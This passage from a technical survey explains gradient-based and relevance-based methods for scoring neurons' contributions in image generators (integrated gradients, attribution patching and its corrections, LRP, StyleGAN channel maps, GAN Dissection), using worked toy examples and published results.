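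$$C_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{k}\big(a_i^{(k)} - a_i^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the activation at the $k$-th of $n$ points on the input path. In other words, conductance is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the curve that the activations really follow as the input changes. The contributions in a layer again add up to the difference between the two scores.

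This guarantee holds only if the whole computation passes through the layer, as it does in a plain GAN. In a U-Net, skip connections carry information around the middle layers, and in a diffusion transformer, the residual stream bypasses every MLP. The contributions of an MLP's neurons therefore add up to only the part of the score that passes through that MLP, which may be a small share of the total.

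Adding up scores across denoising steps can bring back double counting, as it does in the two-step sampler from the previous section. If the sampler starts from zero redness and the early activation is 1, the early step adds 0.5. The late activation is therefore also 0.5, and the late step adds another 0.25, for a final redness of 0.75. With gradients through the full trajectory, the early activation gets 0.75 and the late one 0.25. These scores add up to 1 because the late step's 0.25 counts toward both. Holding the input of each step constant gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to the final redness. However, the full gradient better measures the effect of removing the early activation.

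Integrated gradients also takes more computation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses between 20 and 300 points for one classifier output. For a picture made in 50 denoising steps, using 20 points on an input path takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the network.

Whether conductance gives better scores than the gradient times the activation depends on the test. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' filter-removal test, the damage correlated at 0.92 with the gradient times the activation and at 0.79 with conductance. They point out that removing one filter at a time resembles measuring a gradient, which favours the simpler rule. In another test, they used each rule to pick five filters from which a small classifier had to tell image categories apart. The classifier was 69% accurate with the filters picked by conductance, 57% with those picked by the gradient times the activation,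 and 47% with those picked by the activation alone.

Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a small digit classifier. Integrated gradients predicted the change no better than the gradient times the difference from the baseline (average errors of 255.5 and 255.3 in the second layer), and it took 41 times as long. Ablating neurons together should have favoured integrated gradients, because it accounts for joint effects. The researchers warn against generalising from this, since the simpler rule fails under saturation. Still, the result shows that completeness guarantees only the total for the whole layer, not the totals for subsets of neurons.

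### Comparing two generations

Instead of setting a neuron to zero, activation patching replaces its activation with the value from a second run, which differs from the first in one detail, such as the colour in the prompt. Attribution patching estimates the result with a gradient. If $a_i$ is the activation in the original run and $a_i'$ the activation in the second run, the contribution is

$$C_i \approx (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\text{original run}}.$$

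For a component with several numbers, such as an attention head, the researcher computes this for each number and adds up the results. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that two forward passes and one backward pass score every component in a pair of runs. In a diffusion transformer with 150 million MLP activations per step, patching each one separately at every step of a single 50-step picture would take 7.5 billion generations. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over many pairs, so that a component's opposite effects in different pairs don't cancel.

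The original proposal, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, goes in the other direction. It measures the gradient in the second run and estimates the effect of inserting original activations there. Nanda argues that this tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while inserting foreign activations into the original run tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. For the two invented pixels, with a second run in which both neurons are zero, the directions give opposite results:

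| Scoring rule | Clipped pixel, $y=1$: scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Gated pixel, $y=6$: scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradient from the original run | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the second run | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients between the runs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 3 |

Either neuron alone can light the clipped pixel, but lighting the gated pixel takes both. Researchers therefore tend to miss backup neurons when they use gradients from the original run, and gates when they use gradients from the second run. Integrated gradients finds both kinds, but its scores don't predict the effect of changing one neuron.

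All these estimates assume that the change is small enough for a straight line to fit. Nanda found the approximation decent for a single head's output and bad for the whole residual stream. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced the problem by borrowing from integrated gradients. They blend the inputs of the two runs, $z$ and $z'$, in $m$ proportions and average the gradients:

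$$C_i \approx (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}.$$

They applied the same rule to connections between components of a language model rather than to neurons, and needed only five blends. In a text-to-image model, $z$ and $z'$ would be the vectors of two prompts.

Averaging also allows targets that measure distance from the original. Hanna and colleagues explain this for a measure of how far a language model's predictions shift. The image counterpart would be the squared distance between the original picture and the altered one. This distance has its minimum, zero, at the original picture, so its gradient there is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every neuron a score of 0. The blended inputs produce other pictures, for which the gradient is usually not zero.

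Unlike conductance, this variant doesn't guarantee completeness. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step along the path and adds up the products. If a neuron's activation changes only near the start of the path and the output responds to it only near the end, conductance gives the neuron a score of zero, but this variant gives it a nonzero score.

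### What to compare the picture with

For classifiers, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline input, typically a black image, for which the output is near zero. An image generator has no obvious equivalent, because it turns every input into an image.

Zero activation is convenient and often harmless for a single neuron, because a ReLU channel is at zero whenever it is off and the rest of the network has learned to handle that. But integrated gradients with a zero baseline starts with the whole layer at zero, then scales all its activations up together. Normally, no combination of noise and prompt would put the generator in that state. The image it produces from an all-zero layer depends on constants in its later layers. Contributions to redness are measured relative to that image, which may happen to be reddish itself. For language models, Hanna and colleagues cite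 earlier advice against zero ablation, because the unfamiliar state can break a model even when the removed component doesn't matter.

Using an average avoids extreme values, but the average may be a value that the channel never takes. For example, a channel that is at 10 in pictures with a sign and at 0 in all others may have an average of 5. Kramár and colleagues define a contribution using only activations from actual runs, which rules out both zero and average values.

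Zero is no better as a baseline for the starting noise, because a latent with 65,536 random numbers almost always has a length very close to 256 (the square root of 65,536). Blending two independent noises doesn't help either. Halfway between them, the length is only about 181, so the network receives less noise than it was trained on for that noise level.

A paired generation avoids much of this. The researcher generates "a red stop sign" and "a white stop sign" from the same noise and compares the activations. Both sets of activations come from actual generations, and the two pictures usually have a similar layout. With different noise, the sign might be on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, and nearly every neuron's activation would differ for reasons unrelated to colour.

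The choice of runs determines which neurons can get a score. Neurons that draw the sign's shape are about equally active in both runs, so their scores are close to zero, although neither sign would exist without them. A gate that doesn't change between runs also gets no score. If $h_1$ of the gated pixel falls from 2 in the first run to 1 in the second while the gate $h_2$ stays at 3, the brightness falls from 6 to 3, and the whole difference goes to $h_1$. To find the neurons that draw the shape, the researcher needs another pair of runs, such as a street with a sign and one without.

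Even with shared noise, the two generations diverge. The two prompts make the first denoising step slightly different, so later steps start from different latents, and by the end a grid position may show a sign in one picture and a wall in the other. A researcher can prevent this by giving the network the same latent with both prompts at each step. The comparison then measures only the prompt's direct effect at that step.

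### Redistributing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no second run. It starts with the target score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back from each neuron to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their input. In its basic form, as Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) give it in *AttnLRP*, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k a_k w_{kj} + b_j.$$

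Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $b_j$ is the bias, a constant that the network adds. If two neurons send 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1. If they send 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, so they receive 60 and −58. The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, limits how large these scores can get.

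The rule aims at conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the target score:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = S.$$

Biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb part of the score, so conservation is exact only if the sum includes their shares. As with completeness, the sum must also include every path that bypasses the layer.

Operations other than weighted sums need their own rules. Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance unchanged through functions with one input and one output, and divide it equally among the factors of a product. The clipped pixel's relevance of 1 then passes through the clipping and divides into 0.5 and 0.5. The gated pixel's relevance divides into 3 and 3. These values match those from integrated gradients, but computing them takes only one backward pass.

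A drawback of LRP is that its scores can depend on how a developer wrote the network. Suppose a pixel is the product of a channel, a gate and a style scale. If the code multiplies the channel by the gate first, LRP gives half the relevance to the scale and a quarter to each of the other two. If it multiplies the gate by the scale first, the channel gets half. Both versions produce the same picture, and integrated gradients from zero gives each factor a third in both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* rejects LRP because its scores depend on the implementation.

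Normalisation layers, which occur throughout diffusion networks, cause a different problem. They divide activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the inputs barely changes the output. The sum of gradient times activation over the layer's inputs is therefore almost exactly zero, and LRP loses nearly all its relevance at these layers unless it is adjusted for them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) solves this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass.

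The same paper also treats attention weights as constants, which is a greater loss. Relevance then flows only through the values that attention moves and never reaches the queries and keys that determine where they go. In a text-to-image model, a neuron that steers the word "sign" to the left side of the picture through its query would get no credit for this. Achtibat and colleagues do send relevance through queries and keys, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that their rule for the attention weights doesn't conserve relevance.

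The choice of rules can matter more than these principles. Achtibat and colleagues tested heat maps for a vision transformer by removing parts of the input in order of relevance, where a higher score means a better ranking. The constant-attention method scored 2.53 with the basic rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with a variant that favours positive contributions. Their own method scored 6.19 with the same variant.

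LRP can also improve attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference between two runs but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP computes. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, a language model, this raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

### Relevance propagation in Stable Diffusion

Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, built a website that applies LRP to Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Their program saves over 500 activation states while it generates a picture, then works backward from the last denoising step to the first. It produces a heat map of the latent for each step and a relevance score for each word of the prompt. Relevance passes through the U-Net's neurons, but the published results contain no neuron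 scores.

The program starts from the U-Net's final activation instead of a chosen target score, so its heat maps show relevance for the network's whole output. They can't separate the relevance for a cat from the relevance for the window sill under it.

Conservation of relevance is also doubtful. The program rescales the latent's relevance after every step, so the amounts at different steps are hard to compare. It then assigns all of that relevance to the U-Net's output at the preceding step, even though the sampler carries much of the latent over without passing it through the U-Net. Finally, it turns relevance maps into images with Stable Diffusion's decoder, which is nonlinear and was trained on compressed pictures. Because of the nonlinearity, the values in the decoded map no longer add up to a meaningful total.

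The evidence consists of examples and a survey. For the prompt "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the words have almost no relevance at the second of 30 steps, and "cat" and "sitting" dominate by the last. This is plausible, but many quantities that grow as the picture of the cat emerges would show the same trend. In the survey, 35 participants rated their understanding of how Stable Diffusion generates images at 1.97 out of 5 before using the site and 3.83 afterward. They could have learned just as much from the site even if the relevance scores were wrong.

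Auman and colleagues do not report removing a high-relevance word or neuron and generating the picture again from the same noise. Even checking whether deleting "sitting" changes the picture more than deleting "photo" would help. Achtibat and colleagues did intervene on neurons in a language model. Given a prompt about where ice bears live, they used relevance to find a neuron associated with cold that contributed to the answer "Arctic". When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

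*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) tests whether contributions add up, in a diffusion model designed for this purpose. The model's layers have no biases and act as a weighted sum for any given input, so the contributions should add up to the generated image. The raw reconstruction was noticeably darker than the image, but after normalisation it matched with a mean squared error of 0.0045. The method requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing one like Stable Diffusion.

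### How contributions differ from activations

Activations require no extra computation, while contributions require at least a backward pass, so it matters whether the two give different information. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared them in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. The study used integrated gradients with ten points to score every channel's contribution to the top category for 50,000 images.

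In every layer examined, fewer channels accounted for most of the contributions than for most of the activity, so many active channels hardly affected the answer. In early layers, channels that pushed strongly toward the answer at some positions tended to push strongly against it at others. This tendency was weaker in later layers. A single total per channel hides such opposition, as it would for an image generator's channel that made a sign redder and the wall behind it less red.

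Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that work together, a method they call CODEC. For comparison, they did the same with activations. The groups based on contributions matched image categories better, especially in the middle layers, and were better targets for ablation. For the category "black widow", removing 2% of the channels nearly eliminated correct answers while leaving other categories largely intact. Contributions also guided ablation better than activations in a vision transformer, though the effects were weaker than in convolutional networks.

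To apply CODEC to an image generator, a researcher would need a target score that measures the same thing in every picture. The groups of channels CODEC finds would depend on that score. For example, channels that work together to make signs red might not form a group when the score measures whether a sign is present.

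## Errors of the linear estimate and ways to detect them

Attribution patching and the gradient times the activation both extend the target score as a straight line. A Taylor expansion shows what the line leaves out. If a patch moves a component's activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the score changes by

$$S(a+\delta)-S(a)=\nabla S\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi.$$

The gradient term, $\nabla S\cdot\delta$, is the linear estimate. The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ therefore measures curvature along the patch, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the curvature term to derive a warning score and a correction. They tested both only on language models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

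### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the linear estimate's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the neuron's own activation function. They compared the activation function's curvature with the curvature of the final score with respect to the same neuron. Across three model families, the final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

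This is convincing for attention heads, whose outputs have no activation function of their own. For MLP neurons, the local formula they tested omits the downstream gradient, which varies in size and sign between neurons. By the chain rule, this gradient multiplies the effect of a neuron's own curvature on the score, so the formula could fail even where the activation function causes most of the error. In the language model Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function but 4.3% for neurons patched after it. The activation function evidently matters, and a researcher can avoid much of the error by scoring neurons after it.

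### A warning score and a correction

The reliability score divides the curvature term by the linear estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla S\cdot\delta|}.$$

Curvature hardly matters when the score is near 0, but when the score is near 1, the curvature term is as large as the linear estimate and could cancel it. The researcher can compute the score without the full Hessian $H$ by taking the dot product of the gradient and the fixed patch $\delta$, then differentiating the result to get $H\delta$. This Hessian-vector product needs one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the whole computation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. Adding $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the linear estimate gives the corrected estimate.

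One attention head in GPT-2 detects repeated words, which helps the model identify who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Patching the head changed the target score by 0.765, the seventh-largest effect of any head. Attribution patching predicted 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicated that this estimate was unreliable. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th.

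The score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for concluding that they are wrong. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Detection was far more accurate after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

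If the curvature itself changes along the patch, a single correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. This takes $2K$ backward passes, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks with $K^2$. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

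| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who receives the object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives the object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

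On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five sub-steps cut the error by 82% on one task but by only 8% on the other. Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients along one head's own patch should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M the error rose from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35.

Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the larger models because it would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task. Their method takes less compute, partly because it computes one Hessian-vector product for all heads together and takes each head's correction from that head's part of the result. As a result, each correction also includes the head's interactions with the other heads.

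### Interactions that a single-neuron check misses

The gated pixel from the previous section, $y=h_1h_2$ with activations of 2 and 3, shows why interactions matter. If only $h_1$ changes, the brightness follows a straight line, so the reliability score for $h_1$ is a perfect 0. The same is true of $h_2$. Yet the two contributions add up to twice the brightness, an error that neither score detects.

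The missing information is the mixed second derivative, which describes how one neuron's gradient depends on the other neuron. A patch that sets both neurons to zero, $\delta=(-2,-3)$, includes it:

$$\underbrace{-6-6}_{\text{linear estimate}}+\underbrace{(-2)(-3)}_{\text{curvature}}=-6.$$

The joint correction is exact because the product has no terms above second order. Reading each neuron's share from the joint Hessian-vector product changes each neuron's loss from 6 to 3. These shares divide the brightness fairly, but they don't correctly predict the effect of removing either neuron alone.

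One joint product is enough to correct the total for a chosen set of neurons, but the number of products needed to find which pairs interact grows with the square of the number of neurons. To isolate each neuron's own curvature, the researcher can flip the direction of each neuron's patch at random, compute a joint product, and average over many repetitions. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that interactions make these estimates noisy. For the gated pixel, each repetition gives +6 or −6 for a neuron whose own curvature is 0.

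A single joint correction can fail when three factors are multiplied together. Suppose brightness is the product of a channel, a gate and a style scale, all equal to 1, and a patch sets all three to zero. The brightness falls by 1. The linear estimate is −3 and the curvature term is +3, so the corrected estimate is 0, or no change. Applying the correction at each of five equal sub-steps gives an estimate of −0.96.

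The clipped pixel, $y=\min(1,h_1+h_2)$ with both activations at 1, causes a different failure because its gradient and curvature are both zero. The reliability score becomes 0 divided by 0. Zhang and Wang treat every zero estimate as unreliable, so they would flag both neurons, but the correction would add nothing, even for a joint patch. Only a method that samples points along the path finds the effect. With five sub-steps toward zero, the gradient is nonzero only in the last two, and the predicted drop in $y$ is 0.8, close to the true drop of 1.

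This affects whole networks as well as single pixels. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In a GAN of this kind, the reliability score would be close to perfect however large the errors were. Normalisation and style scales add some curvature, but not at the kinks.

Kramár and colleagues propose a check that doesn't rely on derivatives. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect when a given component is included with the average when it isn't. If each neuron has an even chance of being in a subset, this method assigns 0.5 to each neuron of the clipped pixel, while the gradient assigns 0 to both. They apply the method to components that attribution patching ranked low, to put an upper limit on the effects that attribution patching could have missed. The limit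 assumes that effects are roughly additive, and each subset requires another run of the model.

### Cancellation

Kramár and colleagues also studied neurons whose effects travel along several paths and nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score directly and subtracts 9.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient-based estimate of the later layer's response is 5% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, which is 20 times too small. The neuron then drops out of the ranking, even though the estimate for each path was nearly right.

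GradDrop reduces errors from cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, repeating the estimate, and averaging the absolute values. When the layer that causes the cancellation is blocked, the estimate reveals the neuron's large direct effect. This takes one backward pass per layer. In the language model Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had most underestimated. The benefit was smaller in averages over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

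GradDrop is one half of the method AtP*. The other half deals with saturated attention, where a head attends almost entirely to one position and small changes to a query or key have no effect. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Attention that compensates for a change

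*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head that divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold the value 1. Lowering the match with one position shifts attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. As with the clipped pixel, the output changes only when both are changed. The paper proves that the gradient is close to zero whenever the positions a head attends to have similar effects on the output. In the language models tested, this happened between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average.

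GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so the gradient includes positions that hold other values and no longer vanishes. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. In the GIM paper's example, a neuron with an activation of 3 feeds both factors of a product, making them 12 and 15. Removing the neuron lowers the product by 180, but the linear estimate is 360. A single-neuron check can detect the curvature here, unlike in the gated pixel case. The reliability score is 0.5, and one Hessian-vector product gives exactly 180. Halving the gradient also gives 180, but only because the neuron drives both factors. If it drove only one, the linear estimate would already be correct and halving would make it wrong.

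GIM did well on a benchmark that keeps only the highest-scoring connections of a language model and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. It averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted the effects of the most important single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In another of their comparisons, across all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Some disagreement is expected, because a test that removes one component at a time will make a method that credits backup components look wrong.

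Rezaei Jafari and colleagues make a similar tradeoff in RelP, whose rule for products also splits the credit equally. RelP greatly improved the estimates for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but it improved those for attention outputs less, perhaps because it treats attention weights as constants. It found groups of sparse-autoencoder features in a small language model about as well as integrated gradients with ten points, and it needed only one backward pass.

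### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

Researchers usually check attribution patching by actually patching the highest-scoring components. Zhang and colleagues also measure a small sample of components from across the ranking. They add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 14,336 neurons in each MLP, this method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the top-scoring neurons.

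The sample has to be representative. Taking the median from the top-scoring neurons instead nearly doubled the error on two of three tasks. Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on fact completion, but on another task it raised the error for one model by 52%.

### What to expect in image generators

There is little direct evidence on how large these errors are in image generators, apart from a comparison of predicted and measured effects for weights in Stable Diffusion. The closest other evidence comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn noise into robot movements and, like Stable Diffusion 3, learn to predict a velocity. They changed the written instruction and patched whole layers of the residual stream. Attribution patching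 agreed closely with actual patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

The robot model on which the linear estimate failed combines language and movement through shared attention, much as FLUX.1 combines text and image. But the two robot models also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that shared attention caused the failure. Still, a good result on one denoising model is only weak evidence that the estimate will work on another. The target score was the error of a single velocity prediction, so the experiment also didn't test errors that build up over a chain of steps.

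Judging from how image generators work, repeated denoising should make interaction errors worse, because the same neuron acts many times. For example, if a neuron increases the redness of a sign by 2% at each of 50 steps, starting from 1, the final redness is 2.69, so switching the neuron off at every step removes 1.69. The linear estimate is exact for any single step, and the reliability score is 0, but the 50 estimates add up to 2.64, which overstates the total effect by 56%. The joint correction gives 1.37, which is closer but too low.

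Conditioning should add to this error. In a diffusion transformer, the scales and gates in every block depend on the same summary of the prompt, so altering that summary changes many factors at once. Compensating attention also seems likely to be common, since neighbouring image patches of a red sign hold similar information and can replace one another.

Opposing effects probably cancel too. The sampler carries a red patch forward to the next latent, while the network may treat part of the patch as noise and remove it. GradDrop separates opposing paths like these, but blocking each of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, one at a time, at each of 50 steps would take 2,850 backward passes through the chain.

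The other remedies also become demanding in memory or computation. A Hessian-vector product through the whole chain differentiates the backward pass as well, which takes still more memory when researchers already have to recompute activations to save it. Exact measurements avoid this memory problem, but 256 per block would require 14,592 extra generations for one pair of prompts, so a researcher would probably have to limit them to a few blocks.

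## Channels in generative adversarial networks

A GAN avoids many of these difficulties because each neuron acts only once per picture. Gradient-based scoring of GAN neurons began with *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020), which introduced a method for StyleGAN2, then a leading generator of faces.

### Mapping where each channel acts

StyleGAN2 turns its random input into a list of scales, called "style channels", one for each channel that enters a convolutional layer. The version that makes 1024×1024-pixel faces has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 are for the main layers that build up the picture and 3,040 are for side layers that convert the result to colour at each resolution.

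The method measures which pixels change when one scale changes slightly. Let $F_k(q)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $q$, and $s_k$ its scale, so that the layer receives $a_k(q) = s_k F_k(q)$. The derivative of pixel $x_p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial s_k} = \sum_q F_k(q)\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial a_k(q)}.$$

Multiplied by $s_k$, this is the gradient times the activation. The map of these derivatives over all pixels is therefore, up to a constant factor, a map of the channel's estimated contribution to the picture. (StyleGAN2 also renormalises each layer's output, which adds a correction that the formula leaves out.)

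For each generated face, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman computed such a map for every style channel at a resolution of 32×32 pixels. A segmentation network divided the same face into regions such as hair, nose and mouth. To compare a channel with a region, they thresholded the channel's map to keep exactly as many of its strongest pixels as the region contained. For example, if the hair covers 250 of the 1,024 pixels, the channel's 250 strongest pixels form its mask for hair.

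An overlap coefficient then measures how well the mask matches the region, using the fraction of the region that the mask covers, corrected for area. Without the correction, this fraction would be misleading, because 250 random pixels would cover about 24% of the hair but 20 random pixels would cover only 2% of the mouth. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 random faces and counted a channel as locally active only if it consistently overlapped most with the same region.

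The size-matched threshold discards the strength of the gradient, so a channel that barely changes the hair can qualify as easily as one that turns it from black to blond.

### The cost of a map

These maps need one backward pass per pixel, so the 32×32 maps for all channels take 1,024 passes per face, or about a million for 1,000 faces. Keeping red, green and blue separate would triple the number of passes. At full resolution, a single face would take over a million passes. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023) point out in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* that the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels even after the picture shrinks to 32×32.

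The alternative is to nudge one channel at a time and observe all the pixels together, which takes 9,088 extra runs per face at any resolution. Backpropagation takes fewer passes at 64×64 pixels (4,096) but more at 128×128 (16,384).

In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) needed only one backward pass per region. They started the pass from the region's mask, which is equivalent to using the sum of the region's pixel values as the target score. Eight facial regions therefore took eight passes per face instead of 1,024, which made it practical to average over 10,000 faces.

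Summing over a region can cancel opposite effects, such as when a channel curls the hair and makes some strands lighter and others darker. Shrinking the picture to 32×32 can cause milder cancellation, since each pixel then stands for 1,024 original pixels.

### What the maps found

| Model | Channels in the main layers | Locally active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 31% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 8% |
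| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15% |

None of the 3,040 colour-output channels was locally active. The share for bedrooms may be low because their contents look similar. A channel for fabric might act on the bed, the curtains and the pillows, so no single region would consistently rank first.

A map shows where a channel acts but not what it does there. Channels that make hair darker, longer or curlier can all have their strongest gradients in the hair. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman therefore changed channels one at a time and looked at the resulting images. For each region, they judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled a meaningful attribute, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

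They also developed a second method, which needs no gradients. It starts from a few dozen pictures that share an attribute, such as a smile, and looks for channels whose values in those pictures differ consistently from their usual values. This links channels directly to a named attribute, but only by correlation, so if most of the example faces with glasses are old, channels for wrinkles may rank highly too. The method also missed eyebrow channels that the gradient maps found. Researchers still use it. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applies it to generated monkey faces to pick five channels for each movement, such as opening the mouth.

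A channel's layer limits how local its effect can be. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates how much of a 256×256-pixel picture a single grid position can influence. For an early layer with an 8×8 grid, the area is 251 pixels wide, enough to cover the average face (142 pixels wide). The width falls to 59 pixels for a 32×32 grid and 11 pixels for a 128×128 grid. The middle layers therefore suit channels that control a mouth or an eye.

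An editing experiment by He and colleagues partly supports this. When their system could change only the earliest layers, it matched a reference picture's head pose well (a pose error of 0.67) but its expression poorly (an expression error of 0.028). When it could change only the middle layers, the expression error fell to 0.017 and the pose error rose to 1.21. With only the late layers, the pose error was 0.84, lower than with the middle layers, but the faces came out torn.

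### Removing and inserting channels

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues also began by measuring overlap, but they compared each object's outline with a channel's activations instead of its gradients. In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. A channel's activity alone doesn't show whether it helps produce the object, so they then tested channels by switching them off and on.

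Objects usually depend on several channels, and 512 channels contain more than $10^{35}$ different sets of 20. To search them, the researchers gave each channel a dial between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (intervene fully). They then adjusted all the dials to maximise the average causal effect,

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{inserted}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{ablated}})\big],$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that a segmentation network labels as object $c$. The inserted picture has the chosen channels at a high value typical of the object, and the ablated picture has them at zero. A penalty kept most dials low, and the 20 highest formed the set. This search follows gradients too, but it measures them on pictures that the interventions have already changed, and an actual ablation then checks the result.

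In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove as these tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Alternatively, more than 20 channels may be able to produce chairs, so the remaining ones still do after the ablation.

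Ablating a set of channels can reveal this kind of shared effect. A gradient map easily misses it because each channel's gradient may be near zero, as in the clipped pixel. Insertion can also reveal channels for an object that is not in the picture. The gradient method has no region to compare those channels with when, for example, a church has no door to outline.

Gradient maps can be used to find channels that control appearance. The causal effect in *GAN Dissection* counts labelled pixels, so a hair-colour channel would score close to zero because hair that turns from black to blond is still labelled as hair. Gradient maps also suit small regions and coarse layers, where Wang and colleagues found that choosing channels by how well their activations overlap a region often fails. In a layer with a 4×4 grid, one activation covers a 256×256-pixel square of a 1024×1024-pixel face, which is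 much larger than an eye. A gradient map doesn't depend on the layer's grid, because it records changes in the finished picture.

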